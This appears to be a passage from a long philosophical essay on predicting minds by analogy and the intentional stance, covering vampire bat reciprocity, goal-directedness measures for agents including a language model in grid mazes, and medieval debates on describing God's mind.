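The analogy with lending also yields a prediction about newcomers. A careful lender risks a small sum on a stranger and lends more if it is repaid, and in experiments, human strangers playing cooperation games raise their stakes gradually. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, looked for the same pattern in bats. They caught 19 adult females at one site in Panama and 8 at another far away, introduced strangers in pairs or groups of four, and later put all the bats together, along with some younger ones born in captivity. Over 15 months they ran 638 trials in which they withheld food from a bat and watched which others fed it.

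New grooming relationships formed in about 52% of the possible pairs, but new food-sharing relationships formed in only 10.8% of 996 pairs. Grooming takes a bat little effort, and it came first. The more bat A groomed bat B, the more likely B was to later give A food for the first time. The odds of a first donation slightly more than doubled with each unit of the researchers' grooming measure (odds ratio 2.15). In pairs that went on to share food, grooming of the future donor increased until the first donation and then levelled off.

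The link between grooming and later feeding was stronger in the small cages, where every bat was close to every other, than in the large group, where they could keep apart. This is evidence against the idea that bats groom and feed each other just because they spend a lot of time side by side. New sharing also tended to go both ways. Among adults that had been strangers, 13 pairs fed each other, compared with 4.6 expected by chance. In a comparison of predictors of new sharing, reciprocal sharing had a coefficient of 0.33 and kinship had a coefficient of 0.02.

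So the idea that a lender starts small with strangers has good support, though the bats did this slightly differently from how a banker would expect. They started with a different, less demanding service, rather than with small amounts of blood that they increased over time.

### Where "debt" goes beyond the evidence

Other parts of the debt analogy fit the bats less well. A debt has an amount, but Carter and Wilkinson found no strict balance between what one bat gave and what it got back. A hungry bat received food from four partners on average in a single trial, and exchanges looked most even over long periods. The bats also don't behave as though repayment settles the matter, as it does between a customer and a bank, because they keep grooming each other after food has passed in both directions. The experiments measured food and grooming, and their results would have been the same whether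 or not a bat feels obliged to repay.

The critical prediction, that donors cut off partners that don't repay, is also still unsupported. Carter's doctoral dissertation describes an experiment with seven pairs of females that had a history of sharing. Four of the pairs were mothers with adult daughters. On three occasions over three weeks, he prevented one member of a pair from feeding the other, either by removing her or by leaving her unfed as well. Their bond appeared unaffected. Carter and colleagues accept that nobody has clearly shown that help depends on the partner's past help in any stable long-term animal bond.

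This damages the analogy less than it seems to. The partners in Carter's experiment couldn't help because they were absent or starving, and people often forgive a debtor who can't pay. Some birds seem to make a similar distinction. In an experiment on pied flycatchers, which join their neighbours in mobbing owls, Krams and colleagues made some neighbours appear to be at home but unwilling to help, and removed others. Birds later helped the apparently unwilling neighbours in 2 of 20 cases and the absent ones in 20 of 21. Whether mobbing is reciprocity remains in dispute, and *Game theory in biology*, a review of fifty years of such work, describes the wider question of reciprocity in animals as unsettled. If bats also excuse partners that can't help, an experiment that makes partners unable to give food could fail to detect a rule of refusing food to those that choose not to give it.

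A better explanation may be that the analogy drew on the wrong human relationship. Carter cites research finding that people feel more obliged to repay favours from strangers than from friends, tolerate more imbalance with friends, and may take offence if a friend insists on settling up. A bond that survives three missed meals would be surprising between a lender and a borrower but is ordinary between friends. The primatologist Frans de Waal drew a similar conclusion from the 2020 study, saying in Scientific American's *Blood Ties* that reciprocity rests on trust built up over time and is not a "cold calculation of tit for tat".

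Comparing the bats' relationships to friendship also yields predictions, which biologists can test in the same way. Friends tend to meet in more than one place, for example. Ripperger and Carter (2021), in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships*, used proximity sensors to find out which bats met outside the roost while looking for food, and found that long-term cooperative relationships predicted these meetings. But friendship yields vaguer predictions than debt. It is compatible with a good deal of imbalance and delay, so any particular experiment is less likely to contradict the analogy, and some of its apparent success may come from predicting less.

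A third possibility is that bats share food as insurance. Most vampire bats have relatives nearby, so it is puzzling that they feed non-relatives. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* proposes that helping non-relatives gives a bat more potential donors to fall back on. In Carter's experiment, bats with larger sharing networks received more food, but other donors did not fully make up for the loss of a main one.

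Taking the debt analogy literally can also make people attribute too little to animals. Human lenders can count, remember dates and resist temptation, and some researchers have argued that reciprocity must be rare in other species because few of them have these abilities. Carter calls this the "calculated reciprocity error". He points out that plants, which can't count, cut off supplies to root bacteria that give them too little in return. The researchers had mistaken an incidental feature of human reciprocity for a requirement.

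### The objection that people choose analogies to suit their conclusions

Many people distrust arguments from analogy because the person arguing chooses the comparison. This complaint often comes up in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence. Someone worried about AI may compare training a system to raising a chimpanzee that is endearing when young but attacks its keeper as an adult, while someone less worried could choose a golden retriever puppy. People raise both animals and try to shape their behaviour, and the analogy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet either can make listeners feel they know how the system will behave. These critics accept analogies for explaining an idea, but they think an argument should rest on evidence about the thing itself and an explicit model of how it works.

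The worry is reasonable, because a writer could have compared the bats' behavior to debt, friendship, insurance or even extortion, choosing whichever made the bats look the way she wanted. A poor analogy can also last a long time, as the king bee and the alpha wolf did.

Defenders of the analogy usually point out that nobody has a direct model of an unfamiliar agent at first. In 1984 nobody could have built a good model of how bats choose which other bats to feed, because nobody knew which facts about the bats mattered. The comparison with human exchange suggested recording who had fed whom. Without some such suggestion, a biologist has no particular reason to record this rather than wing length. She may also get a prediction by asking what it would be rational for the animal to do, but she still has to decide what it wants and what it can know.

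Explicit models often depend on analogy more than they appear to. After 1981 many biologists studied reciprocity through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mathematical game in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The model is precise, but it comes from a story about two people under arrest. Robert Trivers, who introduced the theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971, later complained that it was highly artificial, with its simultaneous moves, unvarying costs and only two options. A vampire bat can give a little blood or a lot, groom instead, or find another partner. But the model's assumptions were explicit, so critics could identify the false ones.

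The objection is therefore strongest against someone who uses a single analogy and stops before testing it. One remedy is to use several analogies and look for a case where their predictions differ. Debt and friendship both predict that bats will feed those that have fed them, so seeing this can't decide between the two analogies, but seeing what follows a missed repayment might. A market analogy treats grooming as a kind of payment, so it predicts that a monkey who provides food will receive less grooming when a competitor arrives. Fruteau and colleagues, whose work Carter describes, gave one low-ranking wild vervet monkey the sole ability to open a food container for her group, and the others began to groom her much more relative to how much she groomed them. When a second monkey gained the same ability, the first one's advantage fell by about half. Someone who thought the monkeys were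 merely grateful would have had no obvious reason to expect that drop.

The same approach would help with the chimpanzee and the puppy. If the two comparisons imply different things about how a system will behave once it becomes more capable, people should investigate that difference by studying the system itself. Anyone who wants to use past cases as statistical evidence must also count all the relevant ones, including those that don't support her argument.

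Critics of analogy are also right that it becomes less useful as people learn more. A biologist who wants to know which of two captive bats will feed a newcomer first can now look at how much the newcomer has groomed each one, and comparing food sharing to lending would add very little.

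## Beliefs, desires and intentions as a method of prediction

One way to predict what an animal will do is to ask what would be sensible, given what it knows and wants. This is the intentional stance, which Daniel Dennett discussed in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and set out step by step in *True Believers* (1981).

Someone taking the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

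Someone predicting an agent's behavior usually can't observe its beliefs and desires, so she needs rules for choosing which ones to attribute. Dennett assumes that the agent believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For desires, he starts with a basic list, which for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds whatever the agent believes is the best way to get these. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation, such as a hallucination or a lie. He also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard as circumstances require.

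A rat runs along a kitchen wall every night, so it ought to know the route, and it ought to want food and safety. Someone trying to catch it can therefore put a baited trap beside the wall and leave it unset for a few nights, so that the rat has no reason to avoid it.

### Physics, design and the chess computer

Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about a thing's physical makeup. In the design stance, we ignore most physical details and assume the thing will do what it was built to do. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

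Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would have to calculate how electricity will flow through all its circuits. From the design stance, we could work through its program by hand, which is easier but might still take longer than a lifetime. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer wants to win and look for good moves on the board. In Dennett's example, the computer won't take our knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. We may not identify the exact move, but Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves are worth considering.

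The quicker methods depend on more assumptions. If someone pumps an alarm clock full of liquid helium, we can no longer predict from its setting when it will ring, and we have to use physics instead. Likewise, a programmer who knows that a chess program has a bug will sometimes predict its moves better than a grandmaster who assumes it plays well.

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs and goals to a program could be useful even to someone with a complete listing of it. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he points out that such a person usually can't observe the program's current state, and that simulating the program and its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. If a computer shared by many users won't run one user's program, perhaps the system believes that it has just run the program,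 or that the user has used up his quota. People can often test these guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

McCarthy also imagined robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The robots know the rule and their world's entire starting state, but they can't calculate what the others will do, because any simulation run inside that world would be slower than the world itself. He claims, without proving it, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. If he is right, an agent could know all the physics of its world and still need the intentional stance.

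### The lectern

Successful prediction is not enough to justify the intentional stance. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

But we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The intentional stance is worth using only if it predicts something that a simpler description does not. For example, if the lectern wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world, it would try to return after somebody pushed it into the corridor. Someone who thought of it as a heavy piece of furniture would correctly expect it to stay in the corridor.

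### Inferring a goal from actions

To compare two descriptions of something's behaviour, we can ask how probable each makes that behaviour. This requires a model of an agent that pursues a goal but sometimes makes mistakes. A common choice is to make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value for the goal):

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

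The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is 0, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best action. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If β is the natural logarithm of 2, then e^β is 2 and e^−β is 0.5, so the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%.

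We can also work backwards from actions to a goal. In 2009, the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum did this by modelling people as rational planners and inferring their intentions from their actions, a method called inverse planning. As with impressions of a mind, we apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but the hypotheses are now about the thing's goal.

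Suppose something moves through a maze with ten junctions, each with two branches, and takes the branch towards a piece of cheese nine times. If it turns at random, the probability of that exact sequence of turns is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. If it seeks the cheese and turns the right way 90% of the time, the probability is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 0.039. The sequence is therefore about 40 times as likely if it seeks the cheese as if it turns at random. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 98% confident that it seeks the cheese, and someone who gave cheese-seeking only a 1% chance should raise this to about 29%.

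This calculation favors the cheese-seeking hypothesis because it uses the error rate that best fits the result. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) instead averages over all possible error rates, which is fairer. In the maze, this gives the sequence a probability of 1/110, and the ratio falls to about 9 to 1.

### A simpler explanation that fits equally well

Random turning is also a weak alternative. A wheeled robot could compare the smell of cheese on its left and right and turn towards the stronger smell, with an error one time in ten. If the smell is always stronger on the branch towards the cheese, the robot makes each turn with the same probability as the cheese-seeker. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses is therefore 1, however many such junctions we observe.

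To tell them apart, we have to change the maze. We could block the direct route with wire mesh, which lets the smell through, and leave open a detour that first leads away from the cheese. A cheese-seeker that knows the maze should take the detour, while the gradient-follower should keep heading for the mesh. If each does this 90% of the time, seeing the mover take the detour once favours cheese-seeking by 9 to 1, and seeing it do so twice favours cheese-seeking by 81 to 1. A solid wall would be a worse test, because the smell might then reach the junction only along the detour and lead the gradient-follower around the wall.

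We could instead move the cheese while the mover watches, and leave a cloth that smells of cheese in its old place. The gradient-follower should go to the cloth and the cheese-seeker to the cheese. But a cheese-seeker that didn't see the cheese move should also go to the old place, because it would believe that the cheese was still there. Before we run the test, we therefore have to decide what the mover can know. Otherwise we could explain away any failed prediction by attributing a false belief to the mover.

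A mover that passes both tests might still be following simple rules, such as "turn around after hitting the mesh three times". We could test for that too. If it keeps passing, we need more and more special rules to explain its behaviour, while the explanation "it wants the cheese and knows the maze" stays the same.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues developed a way to calculate whether a system is better described as a device, by how its outputs depend on its inputs, or as an agent, by the goal it pursues. In their experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could react only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allowed more than 100 trillion fixed rules. Described as an agent, it had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and could make mistakes. The researchers gave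 the two kinds of description equal prior probability.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description did better by a factor of about 900. It also did better, by a factor of almost 100,000, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The route was inefficient, but the triangle was unlikely to reach the balloon by chance.

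The results also depended on which agents and devices Orseau and colleagues allowed. One path led towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description fitted it better at first, but the agent description fitted better once agents could occasionally change goals. For a path of 100 random moves, neither description fitted well, yet the calculation gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device. The calculation allowed only these two possibilities, so the 92% means only that the device description fitted better than the agent description.

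A thing can react mechanically and still be easier to describe as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by choosing a move directly from the current position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as the description in terms of a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting".

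This comparison becomes harder if a device can be any computer program. A program can include a planner that takes a goal and works out the best action, so every computable agent is also a device. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description only by the length of the planner, however long we watch the agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising programs for their running time as well as their length. They regard whether something is an agent as relative to the observer, because it depends on what she already knows and how efficiently she can use each kind of description.

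### Measuring how goal-directed something is

MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how strongly a thing's behaviour points to a goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, uses the formula with β. For a given goal, they find the value of β that best predicts the behaviour, and then calculate how much better this prediction is than assuming random choice:

score = the sum, over all decisions, of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

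The mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69. In the maze example, a mover that turns the right way 90% of the time scores 0.37 per junction, or 3.7 over ten junctions, which is the natural logarithm of 40. The score is therefore another way to express the strength of the evidence against random turning.

The measure correctly gives the lectern a score of 0, as it does anything with only one option, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. Anything also scores 0 for a goal that its actions can't affect. Some of the measure's results are odd. For example, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always goes to it, since both are equally far from random.

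The score also depends on which goals we consider. If a goal can be to perform certain actions, anything that behaves predictably gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. This is another form of the lectern problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by considering goals about outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up.

But several goals can fit the same behaviour. In one of their experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid without being blown over a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the actual goal fell as the goal became easier to reach by luck. When the researchers searched for the goal that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. The goal that predicted best was therefore narrower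 than the actual one. Blocking the nearest squares would probably have revealed the difference.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem is general. In their example, a mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now, or it may also go for cheese it could only eat later. If it sees a competing mouse walk away from the cheese, the competitor may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and modelling what each expects of the other quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that goal-directedness scores indicate only how well a formal model fits a system.

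A score depends on the model used, and some finer distinction between goals will always remain untested. But how well a particular model predicts a particular mouse is a matter of fact, and two people who prefer different models can both check it. We can also test finer distinctions by offering the mouse a different piece of cheese, or one that it can't eat until later. These difficulties limit how precisely we can state the mouse's goal, but they give us little reason to doubt that it has one.

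All these scores would also rate the gradient-follower exactly as highly as the cheese-seeker in the original maze, because they use only observed behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a more general result in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an agent's behaviour is guided by some internal model of the world, and derive bounds on how well anyone could predict what it will do in new surroundings from its past behaviour alone.

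Failure is also hard to interpret, since an agent may pursue a goal but lack the ability to reach it. In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure that tries to separate an agent's pursuit of a goal from its ability. They first test what a system can do in controlled conditions, then compare its performance on a task with the best that a system with those abilities could achieve.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a fairly small language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move one step at a time towards a goal square in a variety of grid mazes. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which is some evidence that the model was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout.

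When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who assumed that the model was perfectly rational and wanted only to reach the goal would not have predicted this. We could say that the model also wanted the key, or that it wrongly believed the key would be useful. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, telling the model plainly that the key does nothing should reduce the detours if the problem is a false belief, but not if the model wants the key for its own sake.

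### What successful prediction proves

People can agree that describing a thing in terms of beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well, yet disagree about whether it has them. McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. On his simplest account, a thermostat can have only three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, but thought such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves.

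McCarthy's criteria apply to a whole set of beliefs. The beliefs should be mostly consistent, change sensibly as new information comes in, and lead to actions that serve the machine's goals. There should also be as few of them as possible, so we ascribe none to a stone. Two quite different sets might meet these criteria equally well, a problem McCarthy compares to breaking a code. We can't prove that our solution to a code is the only one, but unless the message is very short, we almost never find another.

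Dennett makes the stronger claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. An obvious objection is that this makes belief depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat.

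Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by him or by another broker, could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't notice this could predict each case perfectly and still not see what the cases have in common. Whether the intentional stance would succeed doesn't depend on whether an observer chooses to take it.

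This is a good reason to think that the patterns are real. It doesn't show that having beliefs is just a matter of displaying these patterns, and Searle denies that it is. He distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which a mind has whatever anyone says about it, from "as-if" intentionality. In his view, as-if intentionality isn't intentionality at all, even in a weak form.

Dennett can use the lectern test to exclude Searle's dropped stone, but the test is a weaker answer to Searle's main point. Searle can accept that the intentional stance helps us predict a chess computer and still say that the computer has no beliefs, because the stance's usefulness is a fact about our predictions. Dennett would ask what more a belief requires. Searle's answer involves consciousness, so better predictions alone won't settle the disagreement.

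In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised a different objection, about how the behaviour is produced. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Its programmers have worked out a sensible reply to everything a person might say at every point in a conversation of limited length. Talking to the machine would be just like talking to an intelligent person, and the intentional stance would predict its replies very well. But the machine only finds the right entry and prints it, and Block thought it clearly had no intelligence of its own.

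One reply is that nobody could build such a table. If a person could say any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 10^60 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Anything people could build would have to produce its replies without storing an entry for every possible conversation. Dennett makes a related point about thermostats. A simple one could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature. If we give it eyes, ears, some geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it needs a much more complicated internal structure and becomes harder to put to any other use. In practice, then, the success of the intentional stance across many different situations is evidence about how a system works inside.

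But Block's argument doesn't require anyone to build the machine. If internal structure distinguishes a believer from a lookup table, then good prediction is only evidence of belief, however strong. Dennett could avoid this conclusion by accepting that the machine would have beliefs, but many people will find that harder to accept than the idea that belief depends partly on internal structure.

How much successful prediction proves therefore depends on what beliefs are. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares the main theories. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a thing has beliefs if treating it as having them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. Some dispositionalists require little more, because they think a belief is a tendency to act and reason in certain ways. Others also require a tendency to have certain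 conscious experiences. Representationalists require internal states that represent the world, and the paper cites an estimate that most philosophers of mind are probably representationalists of some kind.

A representationalist will want to look inside whatever is moving through the maze, which is easier with a language model than with a mouse. Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from their model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the model's own position and the goal's location, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Some moves that looked like mistakes on the real grid might therefore have made sense on the internal map. But a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so this agreement is only indirect evidence that the model uses the map. A more direct test would be to alter the map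 and see whether the model heads for the goal's new position on it.

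## Whether words for human mental states can be literally true of a very different mind

Medieval theologians' scriptures describe God as knowing, intending, loving and growing angry. Yet the theologians thought he differed from people more than any artefact does, because he had no body, no parts and no place in time. They also could not look inside him, as we can look inside a language model when investigating whether it has beliefs.

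If "knows" means the same thing for God as for a person, God's mind begins to look like a human mind on a larger scale. If it means something different that nobody can explain, then a believer who says that God knows her troubles has told us nothing about God.

### Denial, effects and analogy

The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides, who finished his *Guide of the Perplexed* around 1190, thought that these words mean something completely different when applied to God, so that God's knowledge and ours have only the name in common. He thought believers could still use the words to describe what God does. For example, God forms and protects the embryo. A person who did that would do it out of tenderness, so we call God merciful, although he feels no tenderness. Believers could also use the words to deny something about God, so that "God knows" means that God is not ignorant.

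Maimonides thought that we come closer to knowing God with each thing we correctly deny about him. Similarly, somebody who has never seen a ship might get a little closer to the idea of one by learning that it is not a mineral, then that it is not a plant, not flat like a door and not a sphere. This works for ships partly because the remaining possibilities are familiar. It is less clear what we learn from "God is not ignorant". A stone isn't ignorant either, in the way a person can be, so the denial alone doesn't show that God is more like a scholar than like a stone.

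Thomas Aquinas criticised both proposals in the thirteenth century, in question 13 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*. If "God is good" meant only that God causes good things, he argued, we could just as well call God a body, because he causes bodies. He added that people who say God lives mean more than that he causes life or differs from lifeless things. Aquinas held that such words apply to God and creatures by analogy, with meanings that are related but not identical. For instance, we call an animal healthy, and we also call a medicine healthy because it causes the animal's health.

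A medicine is not itself in good health, though, and Aquinas wanted to say that God really is good and wise. He therefore distinguished the perfection that a word signifies, which God has, from the way the word signifies it, which fits only creatures. We still need to know what the perfection is. If we can say what Socrates' wisdom and God's wisdom have in common, "wise" seems to have a single meaning that applies to both; otherwise, analogy improves little on Maimonides' view.

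Some philosophers have stopped treating sentences about God as descriptions. R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1955 that "God is love" expresses the speaker's intention to lead a loving life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Language* (2017) points out that Braithwaite took all Christian doctrines to express this same intention, so they would all mean the same thing.

### Alston's common core

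The philosopher William Alston (1985), in *Functionalism and Theological Language*, tried to state the shared meaning that Aquinas had left unstated. He starts from the idea that two things can have the same abstract feature in very different ways. A meeting and a train of thought can both be orderly. A man and a wasp can both be trying to reach a goal, although trying is enormously different for each. Alston thinks theologians moved too quickly from the claim that God is utterly different from us to the claim that no word can mean the same thing when applied to God and to us, because the difference may lie in how God has a feature that we also have.

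He applies this to minds using functionalism, the theory that our concept of a mental state is the concept of its functional role. The effects of a belief depend on the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it is raining may not carry an umbrella, because she has a raincoat, doesn't mind getting wet, or thinks an umbrella would spoil her image.

This concept leaves open whether a brain, a circuit or a soul fills the role. If God has a state with the same role, then the same word can be true of God and of us in the same sense, even if none of us can imagine what it is like to be God. Alston needs a role to be only part of what each word means, so functionalism doesn't have to be the whole truth about minds. He also has to show that a being like God could have states with such roles, so he considers the differences between God and us one at a time.

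God's lack of a body is the smallest problem for Alston's view. Beliefs and desires guide behaviour, so a God who has them must be able to act without a body. Alston argues that this is possible because acting is, at its core, bringing about a change in the world by an act of will. People do this by moving their bodies, while God could do it directly. Alston therefore drops bodily movement from the meaning of "act" and keeps the rest.

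Alston has to give up more of the ordinary meaning of mental terms if God is timeless. Carrying out a function takes time, so he drops the ordinary sense of "function". Causes may have to come before their effects, so he also stops requiring God's states to cause anything, and asks only that they stand in lawlike connections. Some of these connections hold at a single moment. For example, if someone wants a thing more than anything else, realises that a certain act is necessary for getting it, and believes the act is possible, then she intends to do it. That could be true of a being outside time. But Alston has to leave out processes such as thinking a question over and drawing a conclusion, along with everything about how a state arises, such as perceiving and learning. He concedes that our ordinary words can't apply in full to a timeless God, and claims only that we could devise trimmed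 versions that apply to God and to us in the same sense.

God's perfection rules out still more of human psychology. A perfect knower has no mere beliefs, and a perfectly good being has no cravings that conflict with his judgement, so Alston replaces "believes" with "knows" and "wants" with "recognises that it would be good". Alston also sees no point in distinguishing God's intentions from his actions, because nothing can stop God from doing what he intends. Even knowledge may play a smaller part in guiding God's decisions. Some theologians hold that God decides every detail of the world in one timeless act. On that view, facts about the world can't guide his decision, because there are no such facts apart from it. They can guide him only if he leaves something, such as human choices, for others to settle.

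Alston describes what remains as tendencies. People tend to believe what follows from their other beliefs and to do what they recognise as best, though they often fail at both. God never fails at either, and Alston treats this as a limiting case of the same tendencies. That is reasonable in principle, just as a circle is a limiting case of an ellipse.

How much of a word's human meaning still applies to God depends on the theology. If God settles every detail of the world, his knowledge that it is raining in Lisbon includes knowledge of everything that follows from the rain, but it doesn't guide anything he does. A complete list of truths would have the same logical structure, so that structure isn't enough for knowledge. Alston's account works better if God leaves people free. "God knows her troubles" then implies that God acts in a way that suits those troubles, given what he sees to be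 good, and this is a large part of what we mean when we say that a friend knows our troubles.

### Flies that decide

Biologists can test whether animals' states have these roles, which nobody can do with God's states. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor supports her literal reading of words such as "decide" and "prefer" with mathematical models as well as her evidence about verbs. Scientists develop a model of a human capacity and then try it on another species. Figdor points out in *2. The Evidence*, a post about the book, that the scientists don't get to decide whether the new data fit. A good fit is therefore evidence that doesn't depend on whether the animal seems similar to us.

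One of her main examples is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed to describe how people make quick choices between two options. Suppose someone has to choose between left and right, and the evidence arrives in small pieces, each of which has a 60% chance of favouring the correct side. She keeps a running total, adding 1 for each piece that favours left and subtracting 1 for each that favours right. When the total reaches +3 she chooses left, and when it reaches −3 she chooses right. On average she will need about 8 pieces of evidence, and she will choose correctly 77% of the time. Other values give other results:

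| Chance that a piece of evidence is right | Threshold | Correct choices | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 99.9% | 3.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 77% | 8.1 |
| 50% | 3 | 50% | 9 |
| 60% | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 88% | 19.2 |

Harder choices take longer and go wrong more often. Someone can decide faster by lowering her threshold, but she will make more mistakes. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up continuously instead of in steps, and reaction time also includes time for sensing and moving.

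DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck (2014), in *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila*, tested whether fruit flies choose in this way. They trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour, then gave them a choice between that concentration and another, which according to the University of Oxford came from opposite ends of a narrow chamber. The more alike the concentrations were, the longer the flies took and the more mistakes they made, in quantitative agreement with the model. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer still, especially when the choice was difficult, without becoming more accurate. In *Think before you act!* (2014), published by the laboratory's own research centre, CNCB, DasGupta compares the process to filling a bucket. The fly chooses when the water reaches a certain level, and in the mutants either the water trickles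 in or the bucket leaks.

The model makes quite precise predictions about how speed and accuracy go together. If A is the threshold, v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and we measure both in units that set the noise to 1, then:

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2Av))

average decision time = (A ÷ v) × tanh(Av)

As v falls towards 0, accuracy falls to 50% and the decision time rises to A². In a later study, *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023) found that flies were right about 97% of the time on the easiest choices and not much better than chance on the hardest. An accuracy of 97% requires Av to be about 1.74. The hardest choices should then take about 1.85 times as long as the easiest, whatever the threshold, and Wong and colleagues found that reaction times roughly doubled. This check is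 rough because it leaves out the time for sensing and moving, which would make the predicted ratio somewhat smaller. When the researchers fitted the model to the full range of times and choices, it did much better than a rival in which the fly waits for one sufficiently strong piece of evidence instead of adding evidence up.

The choice depends on about 160 cells in a brain of some 100,000 neurons (Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues, 2018, *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*). Wong and colleagues also manipulated these cells, making them sensitive to red light and giving them a single pulse, lasting a fortieth of a second, as the fly entered the part of the chamber where it had to choose. The pulse was too weak to make the cells fire, but it made the flies choose sooner, mainly when the choice was hard. It also made them slightly less accurate. In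 the model, a lower threshold could explain these effects, and lowering the threshold amounts to giving the fly some of its evidence in advance. So the running total is probably more than a useful way to predict what flies do, because the researchers seem to have found it in the cells' voltage and added to it.

Figdor compares her reasoning to a familiar argument for believing that other people have minds. She reasons that her own choices result from a process of deciding, and that the same model describes both her choices and those of others, including fruit flies. Either the others decide too, or she is a special case and something else explains what they do. The simpler explanation is that they decide too.

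She thinks evidence should settle whether flies really decide, just as it should settle whether roots really search. In another post, *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she compares deciding to seeing. We first understood seeing from our own case, but we now accept that the mantis shrimp literally sees, even though its eyes are unlike ours.

Another of her examples, the Lotka-Volterra equations, suggests a difficulty. They describe how the numbers of sharks and of the fish they eat rise and fall together. The same equations also describe wages and jobs, which follow the same pattern although neither eats the other. Similarly, a good fit shows that something in the fly accumulates to a threshold, but it doesn't settle whether that amounts to deciding, because a bucket that fills under an unsteady tap and tips over when full also accumulates to a threshold.

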